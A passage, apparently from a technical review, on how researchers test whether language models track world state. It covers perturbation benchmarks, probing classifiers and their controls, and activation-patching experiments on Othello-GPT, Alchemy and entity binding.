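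Another way to expose gaps is to change a word or two and ask the same question again. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) does this with conversations between two people. In one, the first speaker asks "Did you leave oranges in the garage?" and the second replies "I left the watermelons there." Swapping the two fruits puts the oranges in the garage. Other changes turn "didn't" into "did", "two" into "three", "all" into "some", or "and" into "or". The rest replace one object with another or insert an odd detail, such as a cake that changes colour when someone claps.

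Models answered yes-or-no questions about 500 conversations that the researchers had altered by hand and 2,114 that came from a partly automatic process. The main score, *robust accuracy*, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original and every altered version. On the hand-altered set, the best models, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, reached 49%, and GPT-3.5 reached 43%.

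These scores look worse than they are, because a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get an original and its three variants all right only 32% of the time. The models were already mediocre on the original conversations, and the small changes of wording lowered their accuracy only slightly. GPT-3.5 went from 71.4% to 70.9%, and Phi-3.5-mini from 79% to 74%.

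A preference for one answer explains some of the errors. Llama 3.2 1B was right on 96% of questions with the answer "no" but only 11% of those with the answer "yes", because it mostly answered "no". A few items also depend on a convention of conversation. Vashistha and colleagues assume that "some grapefruits are in the playroom" means that not all of them are. In logic, "some" doesn't rule out "all", so a model that reads it that way can get the answer wrong while tracking the fruit correctly. All the models were small or old, so the results are not evidence about current large ones.

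The principle behind the test is still sound. Freeborn's test makes only changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and this test adds changes that should alter it.

### Same state, same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar principle into a precise test that needs no access to activations. If two histories lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after only one of them, and the model should allow it only after that history.

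Suppose a key starts in Box A, and the only possible events are moves of the key from the box that contains it.

| History | Where the key is now | Is "Move the key from Box B to Box A" possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, then B to C | Box C | no |
| A to C | Box C | no |
| A to C, then C to B | Box B | yes |

The first two histories lead to the same state. If a model allows the move from Box B after one but not the other, it treats one state as two, which is a failure of *compression*. If it allows exactly the same moves after the last two histories, it treats two states as one, which is a failure of *distinction*.

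In this example, one move is enough to tell the states apart, but often it takes more. Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds six discs, and column 1 contains three discs on one board and four on another. Every next move that is legal on one board is also legal on the other. The difference appears only if players try to drop three more discs into column 1, because the third doesn't fit on the second board. With columns that hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

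The test uses the shortest continuations that distinguish two states, however long those are. When two histories lead to the same state, a model passes only if it allows the same continuations after both. When they lead to different states, one score measures the share of the real differences in possible continuations that the model reproduces. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%.

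### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route lists the origin, the destination and directions such as "north" and "east". One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets, and the third contained random walks. The training data did not include the map itself. All scores are percentages.

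| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Real differences respected | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest in traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The first two columns of scores suggest that the models track their location. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But it usually treated two routes to the same intersection differently. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, 31% of its routes became invalid, and when they replaced 10%, almost all did.

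For the model trained on random walks, Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that its routes imply. It contains streets that don't run in their labeled direction and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To check whether random errors alone could produce such a map, they added such errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors aren't just noise on top of an accurate map.

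The models may still have had some kind of map. The random model, whose reconstructed map looks so strange, completed 97% of its routes even when the experimenters replaced half of its turns at random, so it must have kept good track of its location. Its compression score of 50% also results from a strict rule. If the model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, it fails on that pair, although the two predictions hardly differ.

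The low scores of the shortest-route model are partly ambiguous as well, because its training data contained no inefficient turns. When it gives a turn almost no probability, the reason could be that no street exists there or that drivers in the data never went that way. The detours are better evidence of a real gap in the model's map, since they led it to choose turns that don't exist. They also limit what the probe's 91% can show, because a location that a probe can read on ordinary routes may not be available after an unusual one.

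Training data made a similar difference for Othello. A network trained on championship games mostly failed to treat openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both kinds of test. The usual measures had not shown this difference.

Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" and "Ann is in seat 1 and Cal is in seat 3" imply the same full arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored 21% on the compression test. These models are old, but the result shows that a model can answer the usual questions correctly and still judge equivalent descriptions inconsistently.

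### Planetary orbits and partial boards

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits and then trained it further on small new tasks. If the original training had taught it to represent the planets' state, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on that state.

The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when the researchers trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For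 a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

Much of this concerns the laws of motion rather than the current state. Kepler could predict orbits without Newton's theory, and a reader can know where everyone in a story is without knowing any physics. But the model also did badly on 100 tasks that required simple combinations of masses, positions and velocities, so the difficulty wasn't limited to forces. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply, notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear and examines it.

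The Othello results in the same study are more informative about situation representations. After a little extra training, the networks wrote out the board, often with mistakes, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, and tend to merge boards with the same legal moves.

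A language model might do the same with a story. If a novel describes a heavy safe that nobody ever opens or moves, the safe's location rarely helps to predict the next word, so training does little to make the model track it. Andreas's argument that representing the current state improves prediction applies only to the parts of the state that affect what comes next. If so, we should expect partial representations, with gaps in the details that seldom matter.

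### Writing out a chess board

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 real chess games and asked it to write down the global state, meaning the resulting board.

Harang and colleagues compared boards by the moves they allow rather than by the number of correct squares, because a board without a king can have 98% of its squares right and still make no sense as a chess position. They generated random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's board and checked how many sequences were also legal on the real one. The share was about 60% after five moves and fell to 1.5% as the games got longer. Because all four moves have to be legal, this measure exaggerates the decline somewhat. If each move had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from 88% to 35%.

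GPT-4o's own next move was still almost always legal, even in long games. The written boards show that it couldn't reliably report the whole position, at least with the prompt it received. Harang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model failed to track the game, since a model can also make mistakes when converting what it has tracked into chess notation. GPT-4o may have represented only the part of the board that mattered for its move, or chosen moves that are common at that stage of a game. We can't distinguish these possibilities from its text alone.

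## Reading the state from activations

When GPT-4o writes down a chess board incorrectly, the error may be in its internal representation of the position or only in its written description. A probe avoids this ambiguity by reading the position from the activations instead of the text.

To build a probe for the box puzzles, we would run a few thousand puzzles through a language model without changing its parameters, and save the vector h at one layer and one token of each puzzle. We know where the key is in every puzzle, so we can label each vector with the right box. A linear probe has a list of weights w and a constant c for every box, and gives each box a score:

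score(box) = w_box · h + c_box

The probe's answer is the box with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the answers match the labels as well as possible. We then measure the probe's accuracy on puzzles not used in training.

This accuracy means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 would be high or low. We can't tell without knowing how well a probe could do if the activations recorded only the words of the text, not the situation.

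### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to look for the situation that a text describes, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked for grammar and word meaning. They tested two transformers, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), which both have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the continuation.

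Their first set of texts, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. For example, the first beaker has 1 unit of green liquid, the second 2 of red and the third 3 of red. Someone pours the last red beaker into the first and mixes the contents, so the first beaker has 4 units of brown. Li, Nye and Andreas trained the models further to predict the next instruction, then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to read the contents of each beaker.

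The probe matches possible states to tokens in three steps:

1. It turns each possible state into a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown". The same encoder processes this sentence, and the average of its token vectors is a vector e.
2. It averages the vectors of the eight tokens that originally described the beaker ("the first beaker has 1 green" and the comma after it). This gives a vector h.
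3. It picks the state with the highest value of e · (Wh + b), where the matrix W and the vector b are the only things the probe learns.

So the probe has to decode "4 brown" from the vectors of the words "1 green". This can work only because the encoder reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the probe has to read a token that comes after the pouring. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, for example, the probes read the last token of each sequence of rearrangements.

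The encoder processes the description and all the instructions together, and reprocesses all of it whenever text is added. A good result therefore can't show that the model carries a record forward from one instruction to the next.

The second set of texts came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. The probe labeled statements such as "the chest is open" or "the key is in the chest" as true, false or unknown, using the vectors for every mention of the objects in the statement. The test games took place in nine worlds that were not in the training data.

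The table shows the percentage of entities (or pairs of entities, for relations) about which the probe got everything right.

| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a network trained only on these texts | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
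| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most frequent state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Li, Nye and Andreas concluded that the models represent entities and update those representations as the text describes changes. They also concluded that the models learn to do this mainly from their original training on ordinary text. T5's results support this, because it does nearly as well without the further training.

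The untrained network's score of 65% is a reason for caution about the 75% score. A network with random parameters has learned nothing about beakers, but its activations still preserve information about the input words, so a probe can recover "1 green" from the tokens "1 green". The evidence from Alchemy is therefore the gain of about ten percentage points over the untrained network. Complete states were also much harder to recover, with the probe getting all seven beakers right in 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5.

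### Kim and Schuster's reanalysis

Kim and Schuster examined which beakers the Alchemy probe got right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the test items concerned a beaker whose contents matched the opening description. Another 24.9% concerned a beaker that had contained liquid but was now empty, which is often clear from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Kim and Schuster called both kinds of item trivial. The remaining 12.4% required combining the opening description with later changes.

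The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial items and 3.1% of the others. These figures reproduce the published result:

0.876 × 0.868 + 0.124 × 0.031 = 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764

The non-trivial items contribute 0.4 of the probe's 76.4 percentage points, so its overall score provides almost no evidence of tracking changes. A rule that solved only the trivial items would have scored 87.6%, well above the probe.

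The original error analysis for BART supports the same conclusion. The probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6% of those that had. When it was wrong, it gave the original contents 37% of the time and "empty" the other 63%. Together with the 3.1%, this means the probe almost always answered with the original contents or "empty". We would expect this if the vectors contained the original words plus a mark for beakers that someone had emptied.

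Together, the two analyses suggest that the probe recognised about 80% of the emptied beakers. Anyone reading the whole text could easily identify these beakers from the word "drain", but the probe was given only the vectors of the opening description. The encoder must therefore have identified which beaker the instruction referred to and changed the vectors of that beaker's description. This is still a simple kind of updating, though far less than the 75% seemed to show.

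The TextWorld probe's advantage is also smaller than its accuracy suggests, because some statements are true in every game, such as that the chest of drawers is in the bedroom. Kim and Schuster found that giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the game, is right 88.5% of the time, against 96.9% for the probe. The probe avoids almost three quarters of that baseline's errors, so it reads something from the activations. But a sentence like "You close the chest" reveals the chest's state, just as "drain" does for a beaker.

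In TextWorld, the probe also did almost as well when it read one object's state from mentions of a different object. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points for BART and 1.4 for T5. Either the models spread the state across many tokens, or much of it is predictable from the general regularities of the games. (In Alchemy, reading from the wrong beaker was barely better than guessing the most frequent state.)

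### What the reanalysis leaves open

The reanalysis doesn't show that BART and T5 fail to track the beakers. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that the result could be due to the test rather than the models. Alchemy requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix, so a model might represent exactly which liquids went into which beaker and still not encode "4 brown".

The state may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder to write out the state from the encoder's vectors, it got 53.5% of complete states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. With an untrained encoder, the decoder got none right. So the trained encoder must have contributed something, but it may only have put the words in a convenient form from which the decoder worked out the state itself.

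*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated a model on Alchemy by its predictions instead of with a probe, and reports less favourable results that contradict the original study. The model predicted states better when training taught it about states directly.

The original authors don't seem to have published a direct reply. In a 2024 talk, the closest thing to one, Andreas said that assuming no change already gives 63%. When someone asked whether the probe might be detecting something that merely co-occurs with a state, he also raised the possibility that it detects only what the text has said about an object. He said this is probably true, and described the representations as keeping the most recent text about each object together with its implications. He added that they are still structured and affect what the model writes. *(How) Do Language Models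 Track State?*, which he wrote with Li and another colleague in 2025, still cited the 2021 study as evidence that models encode state.

Andreas's description is a reasonable summary of the Alchemy result if "implications" means little more than "empty". The same description would also be enough for the tidying stories, where the latest statement about an object gives its location, but not for swaps.

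Newer models can show the same pattern. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that on box puzzles, a probe read the opening description with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current state with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. When models had to predict the output of short programs, a probe found the given input at 13 to 16 times the chance rate, but the computed output at only 3 to 5 times the chance rate. In both tasks, the probe found what the text stated more easily than what followed from it.

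### The controls a probing claim needs

Each control replaces part of the experiment with something that can't contain the claimed representation. If the score barely falls, the representation wasn't needed to explain the original score.

| Control | What a clearly better probe score rules out |
|---|---|
| Always give the most frequent state | The probe learned only which states are common |
| Always give the opening state | The probe read the original description |
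| Train the same probe on the words or simple word vectors | The text already made the state easy to read |
| Train the same probe on an untrained network | Random mixing of the words was enough |
| Train the same probe on random labels | The probe memorised its answers |
| Test on entities that were not in the probe's training data | The probe learned facts about particular words |
| Split results by the number of updates | Success came from things that had not changed |

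The scoring method can make a weak baseline look strong. Suppose a probe must predict which of seven boxes contains each of 100 objects, or that none does. If the boxes contain 14 objects in total, a probe that always predicts "none" is right 86% of the time. Two more informative scores are recall, the fraction of the objects in the boxes that the probe finds, and precision, the fraction of the objects it reports that are really there.

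Splitting the results by number of updates takes little extra work. For BART on Alchemy, the share of wrong beakers rose from 11% after one instruction to 33% after four. Part of that rise must come from having fewer untouched beakers, so it is best to split by both the number of updates and whether a beaker's final state differs from its initial one.

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of training probes on random labels. Its probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an older language model. For the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary got a random label out of 45 and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled 17. Nothing in English grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy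 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the larger network could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

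The method needs changes for situations, because the location of a key isn't a property of the word "key". *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the order of three objects, then swapped entire state histories between sequences, so that each label came from a plausible history of a different sequence. Control probes trained on the swapped labels scored about the same as guessing from position alone (about 18% for the three objects), while probes trained on the real labels scored between 94% and 100%.

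Probes need a separate control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying activations from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Similarly, later tokens in a box puzzle follow more moves, so a probe could learn that boxes usually differ from their starting state near the end.

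Passing the random-label test doesn't rule out shortcuts, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, but this is too generous for situations. A probe that reads only the opening contents of each beaker would look selective because it would do badly on shuffled labels, even though it doesn't track how the contents change. We still need to look separately at the non-trivial items.

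Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. Other tests had suggested that this method learns little on its own, but it got 74% of the control task's random labels right. Some of that success may come from the activations, since they encode which word is present.

### Changing the rules instead of the labels

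*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a control better suited to tracking. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text shows the grid before and after the whole program, but never in between. They then tested whether probes could read the robot's position, its direction, and whether it was facing a rock, all partway through a program.

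For the control, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but recalculated the states as if "turn right" meant turn left, "turn left" meant move, and "move" meant turn right. A probe that works out the state itself should learn these rules as easily as the real ones. If a probe does better with the real rules, the difference must come from something the language model learned.

| Stage of the program | Accuracy with the real rules | Advantage over the altered rules |
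|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 commands, where some training programs ended | about 48% | about 12 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands, where none did | about 52% | about 4 points |

The figures are for a probe with one hidden layer. The first row gives stronger evidence that the language model represents the state, even though raw accuracy is higher in the second. Most of the raw accuracy in both rows isn't evidence of such a representation, because a probe can reach it with rules the model never saw.

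The altered rules have to differ enough from the real ones. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "left" and "right", the advantage disappeared, because the robot usually took a mirror image of the same path and the labels barely changed. A null result with one set of altered rules is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a representation.

### Why a failed probe is also inconclusive

Belinkov quotes early studies that took a probe's failure to mean that the activations don't contain the information. Results on Alchemy show that this inference is unsafe. Li, Nye and Andreas also tried describing the possible states with hand-made codes for position, colour and amount, which a small neural network translated into vectors. Although the activations were the same, accuracy on BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7% with these codes, well below the 62.7% from assuming that the state never changed. Someone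 who had tried only the codes might have concluded that BART's activations don't retain even the opening description.

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token or layer, it was trained on too few examples, or the model encodes the state nonlinearly. In the grid experiment, deeper probes were generally more accurate, and the gap between their accuracy under the original rules and under the altered rules was also larger than the linear probe's. A linear probe alone would therefore have understated what the model had learned.

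Using a more powerful probe doesn't always help, because the probe might compute the state from the words by itself. A result is most persuasive when a simple probe succeeds on non-trivial items and fails on the controls.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only the property its designer trained it to detect, and it needs labelled examples. Some newer tools translate activations into words without labelled examples or a property chosen in advance. The oldest of them, the *logit lens*, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token predictions. This gives a list of likely next words, as predicted from that middle layer.

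Gurnee and colleagues introduced a more elaborate version, the *J-lens*, in July 2026. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word later. It then approximates an activation as the sum of a small set of these directions. The part of the activation that they capture, called *J-space*, accounts for only 6–7% of the variance, but changing it can greatly affect what the model does.

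A list of words doesn't show which ones belong together, information known as binding. "Key", "cup", "Box B" and "Box C" could describe a key in Box B and a cup in Box C, or the reverse. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether J-space contains binding information, using sentences that differ only in who did something to whom.

In one example, the doctor either treats the lawyer or is treated by the lawyer, and either person can come first in the sentence:

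- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

This design prevents a probe from using word order as a shortcut. The main experiment used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. A linear probe used activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether a person did the action or received it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

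| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything outside J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random directions, same number as in J-space | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The random directions are an important control because a probe that reads 16 directions has much less information to use than one that reads thousands. Probes on J-space did slightly worse than probes on the random directions. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the readable part contains the concepts but mostly omits who does what. Nonlinear probes did not change this result.

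The near-perfect scores for the full activations also need a control, because the probe was trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When it was trained on two pairs and tested on the third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.28, far below chance. At the word for the person, its accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.64, while accuracy in J-space stayed at chance. So the activations clearly contain the roles, but the evidence for one general code for "the person who did it" is weak.

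Dawlah and colleagues also edited the activations. Pushing them in a suitable direction made the two Gemma models more or less likely to name a particular person. But the person's role made no more difference to this effect than it did when they pushed toward someone who wasn't in the sentence. These edits may have been too weak, since a separate attempt to swap one person for another failed on all three models.

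Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at the word for the person gave a clearer result, but only on Gemma-3-27B-IT. The model's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, while it still answered 92% of questions about the people's professions correctly. Removing ten random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The model therefore seems to depend on something in J-space to answer questions about roles correctly, even though probes could hardly detect roles there.

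A correct list of words is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the situation correctly, and a relation missing from the list may still be present elsewhere in the activations. Each test sentence describes a single event, so the test doesn't show whether a readout can follow a change. Dawlah and colleagues suggest repeating the test with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. These descriptions can include who treated whom, but the autoencoder might also fill in a plausible role that it didn't get from the activations, so the descriptions would need controls just as probes do.

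## Changing activations to test whether the model uses what was found

A probe can show that a model's activations contain the key's location, but an intervention is needed to show that this information affects the model's answers. Suppose a model reads two short texts.

> Text 1: Box A contains the key. Box B contains the cup. What does Box A contain?

> Text 2: Box A contains the ring. Box B contains the coin. What does Box A contain?

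Normally, the model answers "the key" after Text 1 and "the ring" after Text 2. An experimenter saves the activations at the word "ring" in Text 2, runs the model on Text 1, and overwrites the activations at the word "key" with the saved ones. If the model gets its answer from those activations, it should now answer "the ring", even though "ring" doesn't occur in Text 1. If asked about Box B instead, the model should still answer "the cup".

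Researchers call this *activation patching* or an *interchange intervention*. An experimenter can patch the whole residual stream, the output of one attention head, or only a *subspace* of an activation (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Patching a subspace changes some directions within the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

The experimenter should predict the new answer in advance. One way is to write the hypothesis as a small program, such as "find the object stored with the box in the question", and make the same swap in the program's variables as in the model's activations. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of cases where the program and the patched model give the same answer. If they agree on 72 of 80 pairs of texts, interchange accuracy is 90%.

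Interchange accuracy can be high for a trivial reason. In the last layers, the final token's activations already encode the next word, so copying them from Text 2 will produce "the ring" regardless of how the model computed it. The most informative pairs of texts are ones where the hypothesis predicts that copying activations will produce an answer the model gave to neither text.

Harding's test erases information instead of replacing it. The simplest method is *ablation*, setting some activations to zero or to an average value. A model may keep answering correctly after an erasure because it has a second way of finding the answer. Replacing information is usually more convincing, because a damaged model could give many wrong answers and is unlikely to answer "the ring" by accident.

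### Othello-GPT

The best-known interventions of this kind used a network trained on games of Othello, with no English text. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The effect of a move therefore depends on the current board, much as the effect of tipping out a box depends on its contents.

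In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with no rules, board or colours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another network without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

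They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by this result because the probe itself might be computing the board from a list of moves, a possibility that Goldstein and Levinstein's example illustrates. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully rule this out, since training might have put the list into a form that is easier for the probe to use.

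The editing experiment is a better answer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one square in an unfinished game, such as one with a white disc. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network continue. They repeated the adjustment at five successive layers because later layers could otherwise restore the old colour from unchanged activations.

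If the new board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 boards of each kind.

| Edited board | Predictions before the edit | Predictions after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

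No game in the training data could have led to the unreachable boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow from them. The adjustment was also chosen only to change the probe's reading of one square, without using the network's predictions. If the probe had been computing the board by itself, we would have no reason to expect an edit that changes its reading to make the network predict the right moves for the new board.

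Editing a single layer also worked, but less well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that several layers gradually build a representation of the board and use it along the way. If so, controlling that representation may require editing several layers, even if one is enough to read it.

### A simpler code for the board

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. Othello-GPT instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

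A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. A linear probe can't name the colour because that requires checking whether two things match, as with the letters in the tipping example, so the unsuccessful probe had again missed information that was in the model.

The new code made editing much easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction d to the activations x at every layer:

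x′ = x + αd

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove these findings and failed.

### Heuristics alongside the board

A successful edit doesn't show how the network works out the board. In 2024, a group of student researchers reported that it seems to combine many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 contain discs, one neuron pushes the network toward representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only that part of the board. It also applies regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

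Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. To test the descriptions, they erased neurons that seemed to detect a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly help the network find moves that their pattern makes legal, but most of these moves kept at least a tenth of their original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding them.

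The network also relies less on the full board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, its layers often compute the correct legal moves before a probe can read the whole board correctly. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a crude rule is often enough. But edits to the network's internal board still worked in these endgames, leaving only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

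The model also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction.

The heuristics mainly concern how the network computes the board, though some people treat them as evidence against a world model. The edits show that the network's moves depend on the board it computes. The heuristics limit how far we should expect the ability to extend, since, as Mitchell points out, rules tied to particular squares would be no use on a 10×10 board. The findings also may not apply to a network with different training. Vafa and colleagues found that one trained on championship games often treats the same board differently depending on which moves led to it.

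### Editing a description of beakers

A year before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas tried a similar edit on text. They gave BART and T5 two versions of an Alchemy puzzle with the same opening description. One version ended by draining all the liquid from the first beaker, and the other by draining the second. They then replaced the first version's encoder vectors for the words describing the second beaker with the vectors for the same words in the other version.

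No text had produced this mixture of vectors. If the vectors record that a beaker is empty, the mixture should represent both beakers as empty, and the decoder shouldn't write an instruction to pour from, drain or mix either one. The table shows how often the next instruction was consistent with both being empty.

| Vectors given to the decoder | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 20% | 38% |
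| Second beaker drained | 16% | 29% |
| Mixture | 58% | 75% |

The replaced words were identical in both versions, so the effect must come from what the encoder had added to their vectors after processing the draining instruction. This is good evidence that the models use that information. But the experiment tested only empty beakers, the one kind of change that the probes on these models could reliably detect, so it doesn't show that the models represent and use the result of pouring three units of red into one unit of green.

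### Binding identifiers

To answer questions about several boxes, a model also has to track which contents belong to which box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this kind of matching, called binding, with short texts about where people live. One text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok".

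They proposed that the model adds a *binding identifier* to each name and each country. It works like a numbered tag, where Alice and France get tag 0 and Bob and Thailand get tag 1. If f is the part of an activation that encodes the country and b is the tag, then

activation for France = f(France) + b(0)

activation for Thailand = f(Thailand) + b(1).

Names have tags of their own with the same numbering. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag number matches Bob's.

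If this hypothesis is right, adding b(1) − b(0) to the activation for France and subtracting it from the activation for Thailand should swap the tags but leave the countries unchanged. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference by averaging over 500 samples and tried the swap on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer that was correct for the original text.

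| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
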